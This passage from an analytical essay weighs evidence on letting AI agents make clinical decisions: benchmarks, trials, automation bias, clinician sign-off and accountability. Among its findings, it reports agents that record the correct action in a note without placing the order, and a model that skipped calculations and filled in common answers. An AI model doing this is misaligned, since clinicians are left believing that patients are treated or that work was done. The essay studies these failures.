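When the two leading agents failed, they were usually broadly right about the care needed but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. They rarely drew a wrong conclusion. In another common failure, an agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order. This would worry a hospital more than its frequency suggests, because a colleague reading the note would believe that the patient was being treated.

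The models in PhysicianBench date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones are considerably better at similar work. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HealthAgentBench*, a benchmark from Microsoft Research, gave six agents 75 tasks using real patient data. The June version of the paper reported about 42% for the best agent. In the current version Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 57%, against 32% for its predecessor, Opus 5. The average conceals very uneven results:

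| Task | Best result | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Building models that predict patients' events or survival | 11 of 11 | GPT-6-astra |
| Answering questions from patient records | 6 of 6 | Opus 5.5 |
| Selecting tumour areas on pathology slides | 9 of 10 | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
| Finding bad data in patient records | 4 of 8 | Opus 5.5 |
| Classifying abnormalities on CT scans | 3 of 10 | GPT-6-astra, GPT-6-sol |
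| Answering questions about MRI scans | 2 of 10 | GPT-6-astra, Opus 5.5 |

Many of the tasks combine several questions and count as failed if any answer is wrong. None of the tasks involves treating anyone, so a failed task does not mean that a patient was harmed. The main results of both benchmarks also lack scores for physicians, so they do not show whether a doctor would have done better.

Opus 5.5 scores 91% on Vals AI's *MedScribe*, a test of doctors' administrative work, compared with 57% on the other test. This gap is consistent with hospitals' greater willingness to let agents handle paperwork, although the two tests use different scoring.

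An agent's reliability also depends on the software around its model. In *MedHarnessBench*, Tang and Wang (2026) ran eight agents on 342 healthcare tasks, with and without extra software that tracked the workflow, verified important actions and enforced permissions. Although the underlying models stayed the same, the software raised task success in 19 of 24 combinations of agent and setting. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a product will match the published score of the model inside it.

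### Harmful advice, and results in real clinics

NOHARM, the benchmark that includes the melanoma case, measures potential harm. Wu and colleagues took 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists and altered the details to protect patients' privacy. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response, and three physicians rated each action for benefit and harm. The researchers compared these ratings with recommendations from 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering.

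Following the advice exactly would have risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. These are not injury rates, and the grading software was strict, often counting an action as omitted when the advice only implied it. Still, if the true rate were close to 2.9%, an agent handling 1,000 such cases a week would put about 29 patients at risk of severe harm.

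Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases, some with AI and some without. Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians who had it still scored below the leading models working alone. This is direct evidence against the premise that patients do better when a clinician decides, but it is not conclusive. More complete written plans score higher, and doctors may leave out advice they would give the patient in person.

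Rankings of AI systems also depend on the test, so a hospital choosing a product could find a respectable study in favour of either clinical search tools or general models. The clinical search tools outperformed the general models in NOHARM. A study in *Nature Medicine* found the reverse on three other benchmarks, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On one set of realistic conversations, GPT scored 88%, while the clinical tool OpenEvidence scored 63%.

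None of these tests measures whether patients get better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues set out to measure this in a trial at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, to work with or without an AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool checks the officer's notes and warns of possible mistakes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

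Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the data were compatible with odds from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading without the adjustment because the AI group's raw failure rate was slightly higher.

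Expert reviewers were, however, more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when an officer had used the tool. An earlier study at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), had similar results. It found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors across nearly 40,000 visits, but no significant difference in patient-reported outcomes, according to Sofi in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges*.

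Penda's tool only advised, so neither study tested delegation, but the trial gives some idea of what an agent might have done. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice behind the tool's most serious alerts. They considered 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. An officer could ignore that 4%, but an agent at A3 would have acted on it. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might well do better.

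### What a high score leaves open

Researchers choose their cases, usually for good reasons. Brodeur and colleagues excluded emergencies, pregnancy, mental health problems, patients with more than one main complaint, and anyone whose primary language was not English. Those limits are sensible for a first study, but they remove many of the patients who are hardest to assess. Microsoft originally tested MAI-DxO on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which all have a known diagnosis, whereas many patients who see a family doctor never get one.

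The choice of test cases can also make AI look worse than it is. The cases in PhysicianBench and NOHARM began with a doctor who needed a specialist's help, so an agent that completes half of them might still be very good at routine prescription refills.

Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task, it will complete a 27-step task only 44% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and agents can often recover from a mistake. But accumulated errors explain how a model that answers nearly every exam question correctly can still fail half its tasks in a patient record system.

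Testing an agent once per case does not show how much its answers vary between runs. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared eight physicians with several AI systems, including Claude Opus 5, on 150 simulated consultations. The researchers ran each general model only once per case and recommend repeated runs in future studies. HealthAgentBench also allows one attempt per task. A hospital would want to know how often an agent gets the same case right on one run and wrong on another.

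Small tests can hardly detect the rarest errors, which may matter most. If an agent severely harmed one patient in 10,000, a 100-case test would have a 99% chance of showing no such harm. Testers would need about 30,000 cases in a row without severe harm to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the Penda trial, estimates that the trial would have needed about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failure, about 14 times as many as took part.

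Trials of clinical agents are scarce. Ardic finds that the evidence still consists largely of technical validation studies, proofs of concept and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care. Hospitals that wait for large trials may wait a long time, and the agents tested will be several versions old by the time the results are published.

### Whether an agent's errors are harder to foresee

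Hospitals know that doctors make more mistakes when they are exhausted or working outside their specialty, so they limit shifts and clinical privileges. Agents can fail in ways that few managers would expect from a doctor. In HealthAgentBench, Opus 5 answered 48 of 51 questions about patient records correctly when they were split across five tasks, but only 27 when the same questions came in a single task. It had skipped the other 24 calculations and filled in the most common answers from its examples.

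Opus 5.5 got all 51 right both ways. This progress also means that what a hospital learns about one version's weaknesses may not apply to the next.

Wu and colleagues also changed details of the cases, such as the patient's medical history, in ways that specialists agreed should not affect the advice. Every model scored lower on the altered cases. The physicians in the study saw only the original versions, and the changes might have lowered their scores too.

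Some failures are predictable. Anyone who has read these studies would expect omissions and would not let current agents interpret CT scans unsupervised. The third premise is strongest for open-ended clinical work, where there are too many possible failures to list, and weaker for a narrow task that a hospital has studied closely with the version of the agent it intends to use.

Poor data makes errors harder to foresee because the cause lies outside the agent. ICT Health's *Healthcare needs AI agents but fears losing control* (2026) describes hospitals as burdened by fragmented data, disconnected systems and inconsistent data quality. Agents are not yet good at noticing poor data. For the data audits in HealthAgentBench, researchers planted errors in patient records, such as physiologically impossible values, and the best agent passed only half of the audits.

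Missing data can be worse than wrong data because there may be nothing odd to notice. This is the worry about Utah's renewal service. A doctor has to work with the same bad records but can also examine the patient, and may realise that she looks far too well for the numbers to be right.

### One fault, many patients

Suppose a network of 50 clinics receives 100,000 requests a year for a drug whose dose depends on kidney function. (All figures here are invented.) Its doctors make dangerous dosing errors in 2% of cases, spread evenly across all kinds of patient. An agent makes such errors in 1% of cases. But 2,000 patients had their kidney tests at an outside laboratory, and the results are in scanned documents that the agent cannot read. It treats their kidney function as normal, which is wrong for half of them.

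| Patients | Number | Errors by doctors | Errors by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney test readable | 98,000 | 1,960 (2%) | 0 |
| Kidney test in a scanned document | 2,000 | 40 (2%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| All | 100,000 | 2,000 (2%) | 1,000 (1%) |

The agent halves the number of errors overall, but it makes patients with a scanned result 25 times as likely to get a dangerous dose. A network that looked only at the average error rate would miss this increase and adopt the agent.

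An AI agent's errors are correlated because they share a cause, whereas doctors' errors mostly have separate causes. If a doctor misreads a test result late on a Friday, the mistake affects one patient, and another doctor may read the same result correctly. If every clinic uses the same agent, a flaw in it exposes patients at all of them to the same mistake.

The pattern would be easy to miss. A test on 500 typical requests would include about ten patients with scanned results and about five errors, so the agent would score 99%. After launch, each clinic would see about 20 errors a year and might attribute each one to chance.

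Once somebody finds the pattern, the errors are easier to prevent because they share a cause. The network can make the agent escalate every patient without a readable test. If doctors then treat those 2,000 patients with their usual 2% error rate, the total falls to 40 errors a year, compared with 2,000 when doctors handled everything. No training course would reduce the doctors' errors that much. Correlated error is therefore a strong argument against delegation while the affected group is unknown, but a fairly weak one afterwards. An agent with calibrated confidence could escalate these patients even before anyone had identified the group, because its confidence would be low for them.

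There is some evidence that real models' errors are correlated. In NOHARM, a model's results on different versions of the same case tended to be similar, so rewording a question is a poor substitute for a second opinion. Teams of models from different companies did 2.6 percentage points better than models reviewing their own work. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that different companies' models make partly different errors. The gain is small, though, and a hospital that used one model to check another would still be exposed to the errors they share.

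Doctors can also make the same mistakes as each other, because they learn from the same textbooks and guidelines. American doctors, for example, overprescribed opioids for years. But that happened only because many doctors changed how they prescribed, whereas a single software update could change an agent's prescribing overnight in every clinic that uses it.

### Compared with a doctor, or with no care

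Wu and colleagues argue that the risks of AI advice should be compared with those of the alternatives, since they found that doing nothing had more potential for harm than any of the models. This comparison matters most where doctors are scarce. According to Agweyu and colleagues, sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Where no clinician is available to approve an AI agent's decision, requiring approval may mean that the patient gets no care.

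But an agent should be compared with no care only where the patient would otherwise go without. A patient at Mass General Brigham would see a doctor anyway. Even in Kenya, Penda's patients were already seeing clinical officers. An agent that orders a test also does little good if no laboratory can perform it.

Human care does not always compare favourably with AI agents. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that, in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system. Sofi reports that two patients died during the earlier Penda study, and that both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the AI's alerts. This evidence undermines any assumption that care is safe because a person provides it, but it does not show that the same software would have been safe on its own.

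For a well-staffed hospital, the most relevant alternative to an agent is a doctor who uses AI. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians in their study had added all the AI's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outperformed both the physicians and the AI as they had used it. In practice, the physicians left out many of the AI's good suggestions. The physicians' plans and the AI's recommendations each included things the other missed, which is a good reason to keep both, provided doctors use the AI's suggestions.

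### Prudence or bias

ICT Health observes that healthcare is often more comfortable with familiar human error than with the possibility of unfamiliar machine error. Experiments suggest that bias at least partly explains this. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, with money at stake. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found that people were less willing to use a medical service when a machine provided it, even if they knew the machine was as accurate as a human.

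However, the participants in these experiments knew how the machine compared with the human on the same task. Hospitals usually lack that information, and often have to extrapolate from simulated cases, an older version of the model and patients treated elsewhere. Some people who have seen AI do well are also cautious. According to KIOS, none of the people involved in the *Science* study believes that its findings support replacing doctors with AI.

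It is reasonable to prefer a known 2% error rate to an apparent 1% rate if the errors behind the 1% might be concentrated in one group of patients, like those with the scanned kidney tests. The preference becomes a bias when it persists despite good evidence about that group, or when a hospital holds agents to a standard it would never apply to its staff. No doctor could meet Northwestern's tolerance for error of "essentially zero". A hospital could instead set a demanding but achievable standard by requiring an agent to make serious errors no more often than its own doctors do in each major group of patients.

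## Whether a clinician's sign-off is a real check

Hospitals usually guard against agents' errors by requiring a clinician to approve each proposal. This protects patients only if clinicians reject the bad proposals and approve the good ones, and they have little time to review each one.

Suppose a doctor needs four minutes to handle a refill request herself. To check an agent's proposal properly, she has to open the record, read the recent results and think about what the agent may have missed. That might take three and a half minutes, which saves her only 30 seconds. If she just glances at the proposal and approves it, she saves nearly all of the four minutes, but the agent has in practice made the decision.

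A more accurate agent does not remove this dilemma. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes an "accountability paradox", in which clinicians are professionally obliged to verify everything, however accurate the AI is.

Some clinicians evidently do check. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians had to edit nearly every draft before it went out, and measured time savings were inconsistent. Checking can also work very well. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a doctor who checks a note was usually in the room when the patient spoke and can easily spot a garbled sentence, whereas a doctor who approves an agent's prescription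 may know the patient only from the record.

### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review by Sánchez (2026), reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, and the fake product was wrong far more often than real ones, so the effect in a clinic could be much smaller.

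An obvious remedy is to teach doctors to be sceptical of AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

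The physicians with error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-recommendation group. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

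The trial shows that AI errors can still mislead doctors who have had 20 hours of training. Sánchez points out that it cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. There was also no group without AI, so some of the 14-point gap may reflect correct advice that the second group never got, rather than harm from the errors.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how many errors a reviewer catches, because its participants answered each question before they saw the AI's answer. The 46 physicians, all working in dermatology, made 736 decisions, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of those (65%).

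Physicians resisted the AI's wrong answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one of its citations supported it, compared with 23 of 25 when none seemed to. These groups are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random. Still, a hospital that asks for sources so that doctors can check an agent's work may also make the agent's mistakes more persuasive. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not solve the problem either.

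The 65% also overstates how well review works, because it covers only the 48 decisions in which the physician had been right at first. The study's counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 decisions. Reviewers are unlikely to catch errors they would have made themselves, and none of the other 44 decisions, in which the physician had also been wrong at first, ended with the right answer. So the physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases, about a third.

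Such shared errors may be common. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI assistant with 13 Spanish family doctors in 260 simulated consultations. The paper's author affiliations include the company that makes the assistant. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could not see it still gave the same wrong diagnosis 39% of the time. Doctors who could see it did so 56% of the time, although the difference could be due to chance.

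Clinicians can also overlook what an AI has missed. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, but Wu and colleagues found that most of the severe errors in AI advice were omissions, so clinicians most need to catch these when they sign off.

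In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice misled doctors about as much when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to an AI.

Doctors do not always follow bad advice from an AI. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A panel of five experts had already rated every possible treatment. Always following the AI's single recommendation would have led to an optimal choice in 31.8% of decisions, but physicians who saw it chose optimally in 56.3%. They often started from a poor recommendation and moved to a slightly different dose. Even so, they chose the AI's exact plan more often than unaided physicians did, and the increase was about the same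 for poor recommendations as for good ones.

There is less evidence from real care. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, researchers could not tell notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help apart from notes by doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot, although the chatbot and the doctors may have agreed.

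These results vary a lot, and I expect the conditions of review explain some of the variation. The sepsis physicians were specialists working on one hard case at a time, and they took a median of 106 seconds per decision. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A clinician working through a long queue of unfamiliar patients has more reason to defer than those specialists did.

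### AI alone and clinicians with AI

Clinicians generally do better with AI than without it. In November 2026, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* reported that nine primary care physicians raised their adherence to guidelines from 50.5% to 70.0% after reviewing an AI's recommendations, and made very few changes for the worse. But to decide whether sign-off adds anything, a hospital needs to compare clinicians using AI with the AI alone.

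Four experiments allow that comparison. In the oldest, a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues gave complex written cases to 50 physicians, some of whom had access to GPT-4. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues later tested 70 American physicians with a version of GPT-4 they had set up to compare its reasoning with the doctor's.

| Study, newest first | Task | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
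|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sivaraman and colleagues | Treating complex sepsis | 47.1% | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Everett and colleagues | Diagnosing written cases | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Goh and colleagues | Diagnosing written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |

The 87.5% can be calculated from Chanda and colleagues' counts of right and wrong answers. The sepsis figure for clinicians with AI covers only those who saw a single recommendation, and their advantage over unaided physicians was not statistically significant. The difference between AI alone and clinicians with AI in the study by Everett and colleagues was not statistically significant either.

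Physicians using AI did better than the AI itself only in the sepsis experiment, where the AI was worse than they were to begin with. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, likewise found that pairing people with AI helped when the people were already better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The article reports on a *JAMA* essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, who conclude that once an AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having physicians correct its errors will probably make care worse.

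Such physicians would be trusting the AI too little. When Chanda's physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 64% of the time. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School found a similar problem among 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, but using it did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight. Clinicians can therefore err by trusting the AI either too much or too little.

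The *JAMA* essay goes somewhat further than its evidence supports. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that nearly all the data come from written cases and simulations, and that the essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. One of the essay's co-authors runs an AI clinic company, and another invests in that company and in OpenAI.

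A doctor in a clinic may know something the AI doesn't, such as that the patient stopped taking her tablets a month ago, whereas in a written case the AI has all the information the doctor has. Average scores also give very different errors the same weight. A reviewer who slightly lowers an agent's average score may well be worth having if they stop a fatal infusion.

### What a thousand approvals cost

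In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer spends two minutes on each proposal, catches ten of the errors and misses the other ten. Her review takes just over 33 hours, or 3 hours and 20 minutes for each error caught. Catching a dangerous dose is worth that much time, but catching a needless blood test is not.

Suppose the agent improves and the reviewer, seeing fewer errors, pays less attention but still spends two minutes on each proposal.

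| Wrong proposals in 1,000 | Share the reviewer catches | Errors caught | Errors that reach patients | Review time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 | 11 hours |
| 2 | 10% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 167 hours |

Between the first row and the second, the agent's errors fall by half, but the errors that reach patients fall by only 30%. If the reviewer had stopped checking altogether, ten errors would still have reached patients, so the better agent would have made nobody safer. In the last row, she works for about a month to catch one error.

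The two-minute estimate may be too low. In the simulations that *For the record* cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, 1,000 approvals would take 75 hours.

The decline in attention is an assumption. None of the experiments above measured how the share of errors caught changes as errors become rarer, and most used far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) warns that reviewing every message can lead to mistakes through fatigue, but a rare error might also stand out more.

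The table also assumes that the reviewer never changes a good proposal into a bad one. If she did this to 1% of the 980 good proposals in the first row, she would add about ten errors and cancel out the ten she caught. In the last row, if all errors are equally serious, making even one good proposal bad would do five times as much harm as her checking prevents.

### Whether clinicians lose the ability to check

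A reviewer who relies on a machine for long enough may also lose the ability to judge a case without it (deskilling). Nearly three-quarters of clinicians in an industry survey worry about this, but the AAMC, an association of American medical schools and teaching hospitals, finds little empirical evidence so far that it will be widespread.

Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced such a tool. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction (795) and the three months after (648). The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

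The before-and-after comparison cannot show that the AI caused the fall in detection that followed its arrival. No group of doctors went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that it is unclear how the later patients came to be examined without AI, and that the study does not report how long doctors spent looking. If doctors sent the more suspicious cases to the AI, for example, detection without it would fall even if their skills had not changed. However, the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and that difference would be expected to raise detection. Detection of advanced adenomas did not change.

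A larger Norwegian study found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after the researchers withdrew it. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

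The Norwegian result does not quite rebut the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling could be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients during the later period and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The AI also made no significant difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. A Japanese study fits the idea of temporary deskilling less well. *Reply to Henry and East* reports that its doctors worked both with and without AI throughout, and that their detection held up.

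Deskilling is therefore possible but unproven, even in colonoscopy. Spotting polyps on a moving image is also very different from noticing that an agent has overlooked a potassium result. Hospitals that rely on sign-off could occasionally test their clinicians on cases without AI, much as Sánchez proposes.

### Making review stronger

One way out of the dilemma is to have the reviewer check only the proposals most likely to be wrong. Rajpurkar proposes that AI should read the cases in which it is confident and clinicians should handle the rest. In the example with 20 errors, suppose the agent flags its 100 lowest-confidence proposals, and 15 of the errors are among them. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each proposal catches 12. Eight errors reach patients instead of ten, and the review takes 500 minutes instead of 2,000. But if only five of the errors are among the flagged proposals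 and she catches four, 16 reach patients.

Selective review therefore depends on the agent's confidence being calibrated, meaning that the agent is right in nine out of ten cases it rates as 90% certain. This review fails if the agent is confident but wrong, as it might be about patients whose kidney tests it cannot read.

Some evidence supports directing physicians' attention to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 physicians trained to use AI, who again received ChatGPT recommendations with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, and a traffic light and score for each recommendation, based on ratings by three models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true benefit could be as small as 1.4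 points. If all three models shared an error, the light would presumably stay green.

A Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women provides much stronger evidence. An AI's risk score helped determine whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 with standard double reading, while radiologists' workload fell by 44%, according to Sánchez. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI. But a radiologist still read every image, so the trial supports varying the amount of review, not abolishing it.

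Another proposal is to make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. When Everett and colleagues tested this, physicians who answered first scored 82% overall and those who saw the AI first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians who saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among physicians who followed the instructions, answering first took about a minute and a half longer per case.

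That test was rather unfair to the idea of committing to an answer first, which is meant to protect patients when the AI is wrong. The AI was usually right in that test, so following it usually helped. But the physicians in Chanda's study had all committed first, and in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI contradicted a correct answer, they still gave it up.

The doctor can also sway the AI. In a sample of Everett's cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the AI went first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should have the AI record its answer before it receives the doctor's.

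Hospitals can also audit a sample of decisions afterwards. Checking 50 of the 1,000 proposals for ten minutes each would again take 500 minutes. At a 2% error rate, there is a 64% chance that the sample contains at least one error, but at 0.2% the chance is about 10%. An audit usually comes too late to help the patients in the sample, but it is better at revealing faults that affect many patients, especially if the hospital deliberately includes unusual groups. Somebody then has to correct the agent. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* describes oversight without this step as "monitoring without learning".

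A hospital could measure its own reviewers in a similar way by slipping known errors into their queue, with a safeguard to stop any they approve from reaching patients. It would then have its own figure for the share of errors caught, instead of an estimate based on dermatologists or radiologists.

### More autonomy or less

Emanuel and his co-authors see weak review as a reason to let the AI work alone. If clinicians catch few errors and sometimes make good proposals worse, removing their review saves time and may improve care. But weak review can also be a reason for less autonomy. A hospital that allowed an agent to work at A2 because a clinician would catch its mistakes may in practice be running it at A3, though nobody has decided that it is safe enough to run at that level.

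I think the case for less autonomy starts out stronger, because a weak check is still better than none if it stops more errors than it adds. In the first row of the table, removing the reviewer would double the errors that reach patients, from 10 to 20. The argument for removing her is convincing only if a hospital has good evidence that the agent does at least as well alone as with a reviewer, on the same task and with similar patients, and for most clinical decisions no hospital has that evidence.

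Hospitals may also value a signature because it shows whom to hold responsible, but assigning responsibility does not make the check itself more effective. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Clinician's Veto* that it can also leave clinicians liable for actions they do not really control.

A hospital that finds its reviewers catch few errors should therefore ask whether it would accept the agent's error rate without review. If so, as it might for reminders about overdue blood tests, having clinicians approve every case mostly wastes their time, and audits would do more good. Otherwise, the hospital should improve the review or give the agent less to do.

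## Who answers for harm when no clinician made the decision

A hospital that stops requiring clinicians to sign off on an agent's decisions saves them time, but it loses the person who would have had to explain each decision. Suppose an agent renews a prescription by itself and the patient ends up in intensive care. Her family will want to know why she got the drug, whether someone made a mistake and what will change. If the hospital replies only that the software followed its rules, they will probably feel that nobody has answered them.

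Some critics think AI agents should not be given decisions about patient care, however accurate they become, because software cannot be held to account as physicians can. *An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems*, an essay published by Becker's Hospital Review, argues that people trust physicians partly because they trust the system that holds physicians to account. Patients can sue physicians, and licensing boards and hospitals can discipline them. According to the essay, these procedures compensate patients, give physicians a reason to be careful, leave a record that others can learn from and show the public that the medical profession takes its failures seriously. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* adds that clinicians cannot transfer their accountability to a system that has no capacity for ethical judgement.

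The argument has two premises:

1. A hospital should give authority over patients only where patients can hold someone to account for any harm.
2. When an agent acts alone, patients cannot hold anyone to account.

Whether either premise is true depends on what "hold to account" means.

### Causing harm, answering for it and being to blame

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver still owes the family an explanation and an apology. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, compares this with an example from the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, in which you open a door and break a vase that you had no reason to expect behind it. In Kiener's view, you do not owe anyone an explanation, even though you caused the damage.

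Kiener explains the difference by looking at what each person had a duty to prevent. Drivers have a duty to avoid hitting people, but nobody has a duty to avoid breaking vases that are hidden from them. On this account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to prevent it. They are to blame only if they were also at fault, for example by being careless.

Doctors have a professional duty to prevent harm to their patients. Giubilini points out that a doctor who misses an early skin cancer therefore has to explain what happened, even if any competent colleague would have missed it too.

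Malpractice and product law determine who is legally liable for harm. Someone can be morally accountable without being legally liable, or the reverse, according to Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) in *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. The term comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

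1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee what it will do.
2. The maker loses control and foresight when the machine learns from experience and changes its own behaviour.
3. The operator often cannot make up for this, because the machine is too fast, has more information or works where no expert is available.
4. So for some of the machine's actions, nobody is responsible.

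A further assumption is that the machine cannot be responsible either. Matthias argues that the operating manual divides responsibility for an ordinary machine. The manufacturer sets out in the manual what the machine will do. An operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else. A machine that rewrites its own rules has no such manual, so responsibility cannot be divided this way.

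One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but accepted more false alarms, which can cause patients distress and expense. Matthias considers having an expert check each diagnosis, but the program exists because there is no expert to do it.

This example does not support his conclusion very well. The designers knew there would be false alarms and accepted them, so patients can reasonably ask the designers to defend that choice.

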